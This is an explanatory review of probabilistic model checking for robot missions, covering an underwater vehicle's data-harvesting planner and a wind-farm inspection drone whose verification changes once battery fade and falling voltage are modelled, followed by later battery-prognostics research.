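When the researchers added more noise to a trained robot's sensors, safety and robustness fell while resilience and detection rose. The rise in resilience may be misleading because the score leaves out runs that end in a crash, and with more noise many of the worst runs crashed.

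For brevity, Dong and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities as plain frequencies, though they note that Bayesian estimators would fit into the same framework. Using frequencies brings back the problem that the conservative estimator was meant to solve. If 300 runs contain no crash, the chain gives a crash probability of zero, although a robot that crashes on 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a crash. Distance alone is also a crude measure of risk, because the chain treats a robot 1.5 metres from a wall the same whether it is driving towards the wall or away from it.

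### A planner tested on a real vehicle

Other researchers have used model checking to choose robots' actions in the field. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a long-running project with mobile robots in offices and care homes, where the control software repeatedly ran model checking as the map of the building changed. They also describe an underwater vehicle trial that Budd, Salavasidis and colleagues carried out in Loch Ness, a Scottish lake, and reported in *Probabilistic Planning for AUV Data Harvesting from Smart Underwater Sensor Networks* (2022).

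The vehicle had to collect data from five underwater sensors within a time limit, giving priority to the most valuable data. What each sensor held was not known in advance. The vehicle's position was also uncertain, since a low-cost vehicle's estimate of its own position, made without outside help, can be off by 10% to 30% of the distance travelled. Budd and colleagues simulated each leg of the journey many times and counted the outcomes to estimate where the vehicle would end up and how long the leg would take.

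Budd and colleagues used PRISM to solve the resulting decision problem before the mission, then loaded the solution onto the vehicle as a table that gives an action for each situation. Like the stored formulas in the valve-turning study, the table reduces how much the vehicle's limited computer has to calculate. The vehicle can respond to what it learns about the sensors' contents, but its navigation probabilities stay fixed even if the water behaves differently from the simulation.

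The planner outperformed hand-designed rules of the kind operators had used before, both in simulation and in the lake trial. The trial measured how much valuable data the vehicle brought back, but it did not test a predicted probability of failure, which the valve-turning check is supposed to supply.

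## How do battery wear and voltage change the verification of a drone mission?

An operator can lose a robot to an empty battery even if everything else works. The valve-turning model leaves the battery out, and most earlier verification studies that included a battery treated it much like a fuel tank. In *Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics*, Zhao, Osborne and colleagues (2019) examined how much that simplification changes the verification results for a drone that inspects an offshore wind farm. Battery prognostics is part of prognostics and health management, a group of techniques for tracking a component's condition and forecasting its decline.

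### Fading capacity and falling voltage

A drone's battery loses a little capacity with every recharge, and its voltage drops as it discharges. Electrical power is voltage times current, so a drone that needs constant power draws more current towards the end of a flight. Charge, measured in ampere-hours (Ah), is current multiplied by time, so the same manoeuvre uses more charge late in the flight than early on.

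Zhao and colleagues estimate the charge an action uses from the battery's energy E, the flight time T that this energy provides, the duration t of the action and the voltage V:

charge used = (E × t)/(V × T)

Their example battery supplies 180 watt-hours and keeps the drone in the air for half an hour, which means a steady 360 watts. A 15-minute inspection then uses:

At 25 V: 180 × 0.25/(25 × 0.5) = 3.6 Ah

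At 20 V: 180 × 0.25/(20 × 0.5) = 4.5 Ah

For an 11 Ah battery, this is 33% of a full charge at the higher voltage and 41% at the lower one. The model simplifies the gradual fall in voltage to three levels based on the state of charge, which is the share of the battery's present full capacity that remains. The voltage is 25 V when the state of charge is above 75%, 22 V between 75% and 25%, and 20 V below 25%.

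Earlier studies of robot swarms and drones assumed a fixed battery capacity and constant energy consumption. Zhao and colleagues accept these assumptions if the battery holds far more energy than the whole mission needs, but object to them for missions with many recharges, where the battery wears noticeably and often runs low.

### The wind farm model

The scenario comes from an industry survey project. A drone is based in the middle of 36 turbines, set 500 metres apart in six rows of six. It follows a fixed back-and-forth route through the 25 square cells between the turbines, flies at about 10 metres per second and takes an hour and a half to recharge.

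The only random element in the model is the wind, which is either low or high and may switch before each action. High wind doubles the charge that an action uses. The drone takes off only in low wind, but the wind can rise during the flight.

Before taking off, flying to a turbine or starting an inspection, the drone predicts its state of charge after the inspection, assuming the wind doesn't change. If the prediction is below a set reserve, the drone goes back to recharge and later resumes where it stopped. Each recharge lowers the battery's full capacity by 0.2%.

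Zhao and colleagues combined the drone, the route, the wind and the battery into one Markov chain of more than 100,000 states and checked it in PRISM. They reported four cases for a new 11 Ah battery.

| Reserve | Chance that the wind switches before an action | Probability of success | Expected mission time (minutes) | Expected recharges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 1 | 4,700 | 42.7 |
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 7,483 | 72.2 |
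| 25% | 10% | 0.91 | 3,886 | 34.6 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.89 | 5,622 | 53.1 |

With a 30% reserve, the drone always finishes, but it takes more than three days even in the steadier wind and spends about four fifths of that time recharging. In the more changeable wind, it makes about 73 flights to inspect 36 turbines, so at least half of the flights end without a completed inspection, mostly because the wind rises and the drone turns back.

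Lowering the reserve to 25% saves time partly because the drone can sometimes inspect two turbines on one flight. Suppose it starts with a full 11 Ah charge and flies to a cell next to the base in low wind. After two inspections it has 3.0 Ah (27%) left, which is enough for the lower reserve but not the higher one.

The lower reserve also allows inspections that strand the drone. If the wind rises when the drone is three cells from the base, an inspection leaves it with 2.8 Ah, or 25.5%. The flight back takes 2.4 Ah and landing takes another 0.6 Ah, which is 0.2 Ah more than the drone has. With a 30% reserve, it would have turned back before the inspection.

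### When a larger battery is worse

A larger battery makes success more likely over most of the capacity range, but Zhao and colleagues found a dip in the probability of success between about 12 and 13 Ah, even with a 30% reserve. They illustrate this with a simulated mission that started with a new 12.8 Ah battery. After 22 recharges the battery held only 12.2 Ah, and the drone set off for a corner of the wind farm four cells away.

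| Action | Wind | Charge used (Ah) | Charge left (Ah) | State of charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Low | 0.1 | 12.1 | 99% |
| Flight to the corner | Low | 1.2 | 10.9 | 89% |
| Inspection | High | 7.2 | 3.7 | 30.3% |
| Flight back to base | High | 3.2 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Landing | High | 0.6 needed | – | Failure |

The wind had risen by the time the drone reached the corner. The drone went ahead with the inspection because its predicted state of charge afterwards was 30.3%, just above the reserve. It got back to the base but was 0.1 Ah short of what it needed to land.

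The drone would have landed safely with a slightly smaller or slightly larger battery. At 12.1 Ah, the predicted state of charge would have been 29.8%, and the drone would have turned back without inspecting. At 12.4 Ah, it would have had 0.7 Ah left for the landing. The range of dangerous capacities for this trip is narrow, but a battery that starts above it can lose enough capacity during the mission to fall within it.

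The underlying fault is that the reserve is set as a share of the battery's capacity, regardless of the distance home. Here the 30% reserve was 3.7 Ah, but returning from the corner and landing in high wind took 3.8 Ah. Zhao and colleagues report that raising the reserve removed the dip in further experiments.

They also ran simpler models with no fade and a constant voltage, and none showed the dip. Without fade, the drone in the example would have reached the base with 1.1 Ah. If the voltage had stayed at the middle level, landing would have taken 0.4 Ah, so the remaining 0.5 Ah would have been enough.

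For batteries below 13 Ah, the range that Zhao and colleagues consider practical, the simpler models' estimates of expected mission time range from 500 minutes too low to 1,500 minutes too high. They describe this as an error of one to three working days, which could disrupt maintenance plans. They measured these errors against their own more detailed model, since the study includes no flights to compare with.

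### How much depends on the inputs?

The failed landing depends heavily on how much charge a short flight is assumed to use. At 10 metres per second, the drone crosses a cell in 50 seconds. The consumption formula gives 0.23 Ah for this crossing at the middle voltage in low wind, but the figure in the model is 0.4 Ah. With the formula's figure, the flight back from the corner would have taken 1.8 Ah instead of 3.2 Ah, and the drone would have landed safely.

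The same change would probably remove the failures in the 25% cases. A quarter of an 11 Ah battery is 2.75 Ah, and by the formula, the longest trip home in high wind uses about 2.4 Ah, including the landing. Zhao and colleagues call their consumption figures round estimates and the model a first approximation. A real drone may use more charge than the formula gives because it has to accelerate and brake. An operator would therefore have to measure consumption before relying on either set of results.

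The fade rate is also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues based their rate of 0.2% per recharge on a test in which a battery's capacity fell from 1.85 to 1.55 Ah over about 80 cycles. They also cite a loss of 20% over 1,000 cycles, which is 0.02% per cycle on average, a tenth of the rate in the model. Over 43 recharges, the battery loses about 8% of its capacity at the higher rate and less than 1% at the lower one.

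Slower wear would delay the failure at the corner but would not rule it out. At 0.02% per recharge, a 12.8 Ah battery would fade to 12.2 Ah after about 240 recharges, several missions later. It would also stay in the dangerous range for about ten times as many recharges.

The mission times for the 25% reserve need correcting because they include missions that an empty battery cut short. PRISM could calculate an expected time only up to an event that was certain to happen, so the researchers used "success or failure" as the end point. They say they report mission times only when failure is very unlikely, but their table includes the cases with failure rates of 9% and 11%.

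Even if every failed mission had ended immediately, the successful ones would average at most about 4,270 minutes in the steadier wind and 6,320 in the more changeable wind, so the lower reserve still shortens successful missions by at least 430 and 1,160 minutes respectively.

In this model, a mission succeeds as long as the battery never runs out. Zhao and colleagues set the probability of every other failure to zero, although they mention 1 in 10,000 as a realistic figure for each landing. At that rate, a drone has about a 0.4% chance of a landing failure over 44 landings and about 0.7% over 73. A larger reserve makes the battery less likely to run out but adds landings, and the model does not include the risk from those extra landings.

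### Rechecking while the drone recharges

The battery forecasts in the study are hypothetical. Zhao and colleagues chose the fade rate and consumption figures before the simulated mission, and no health-monitoring program supplied or updated them. They proposed joining forecasts to verification in future work.

Ideally, both programs would run throughout the mission using live readings from sensors on the battery. Zhao and colleagues expected this to require too much computing, so they suggested running the programs while the drone recharges at its base, where larger computers are available. The health-monitoring program would use the logs of recent flights to update its estimates of the battery's capacity and consumption. PRISM would then recalculate the mission's chance of success from these estimates.

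In the 12.8 Ah example, a check during the 22nd recharge could have used the measured capacity of 12.2 Ah and found the risk at the corner. Raising the reserve to 31% before take-off would have made the drone turn back when the wind rose. Checking during recharging needs less computing on the drone than the underwater vehicle's continuous check, but it cannot respond to a battery fault during flight.

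### Battery research since 2019

The 2019 model reduces the battery's capacity by the same amount at each recharge, regardless of how the drone has flown. In *Motion-Specific Battery Health Assessment for Quadrotors Using High-Fidelity Battery Models*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found that the type of flight affects battery wear. They recorded the current that a 975-gram drone drew while hovering, moving sideways, and moving up and down. They then replayed those currents in a detailed chemical model of the battery, fitted to laboratory tests.

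All three types of flight used up the battery's lithium faster than a steady current with the same average. Only vertical flight, with its large peaks in current, also caused a sharp rise in damage to the electrodes. On a second, lighter drone, vertical flight again did the most damage, although it did not use the most energy on average. Kim and colleagues measured the currents in flight but simulated the ageing. If their result holds for inspection drones, changeable wind that causes aborted flights would wear the battery faster than one would estimate by counting recharges, because each aborted flight adds a climb and a descent.

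A battery also ages while it sits idle, and faster at a high state of charge. In *Robust Optimal Task Planning to Maximize Battery Life*, Li, Jian and colleagues (2025) simulated a ground robot that charged to about 55% instead of 80% between jobs. This cut idle ageing by 70.3% and added about 6 seconds of waiting. The wind farm drone can save less this way, since one inspection uses at least a third of an 11 Ah battery. Li and colleagues also set a 2% limit on the probability of breaking constraints such as the minimum charge, but they estimated that probability from random samples, and a few tasks exceeded the limit. They modelled the robot's consumption as proportional to its speed and did not account for falling voltage.

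In *Robust Multi-Modal Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Prognostics* (2026), Boutrous, El Khatib and colleagues applied a safety-verification technique to forecasts of battery wear. They described each battery by its remaining capacity and internal resistance, defined the range of those values that counts as worn out, and calculated how many cycles a battery would take to reach it at typical, fast and slow rates of wear. The calculation runs in advance, so a device in use only has to look up the answer.

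According to the abstract, the resulting bounds contain the true remaining life. In the results, they contain it for only two of the four test batteries, even though Boutrous and colleagues had estimated the rates of wear from the full records of all four. A mission check that relied on such bounds could therefore be wrong about an unusual battery.

A drone's decision to turn back also depends on an accurate reading of its present charge. In the failed mission, an error of less than half a percentage point would have changed the decision. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) uses formal methods to check neural networks that estimate a battery's state of charge. The method calculates the range of outputs that sensor noise of a given size can produce, then compares it with an allowed range. It does not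 check how a robot uses the estimate.

Studies that verify whole missions still tend to use simple battery models. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), the PRISM model of a robot in a radioactive area has a battery that counts down from 100 as the robot moves. *Formal Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System* (2023) uses PRISM to calculate the minimum and maximum expected energy use of an underwater vehicle, so that operators can decide whether to launch it. Even if the expected energy use is well within the battery's capacity, there can still be a substantial chance of running out.

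Even a simple battery model, with no forecast of wear, can expose a dangerous logic fault in the control software. The verification tool in *BehaVerify* (2026) found that a low-battery event in one drone program could hide a later critical one, so that the drone failed to land. Users of an earlier tool had missed the fault because their specification did not require a check of the battery.

None of these studies uses a battery forecast to verify a whole mission. *InFoCPS* (Kang and Schobbens, 2020) describes a doctoral project with that general aim for machines that combine software with physical parts. Like Zhao and colleagues, Kang and Schobbens objected that formal analysis oversimplifies energy, and they planned to build models from health-monitoring techniques.

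There is a closer link in SafeDrones, a program for assessing drone risks. According to its *Battery, processor, GPS, and collision models*, the program calculates the probability of battery failure from the current charge, a period of time and several rates, including a battery degradation rate that the user has to supply. The battery calculation has no inputs for the route or the wind. It also treats any charge of 25% or less as a failure, whereas the wind farm drone can fly home on what remains.
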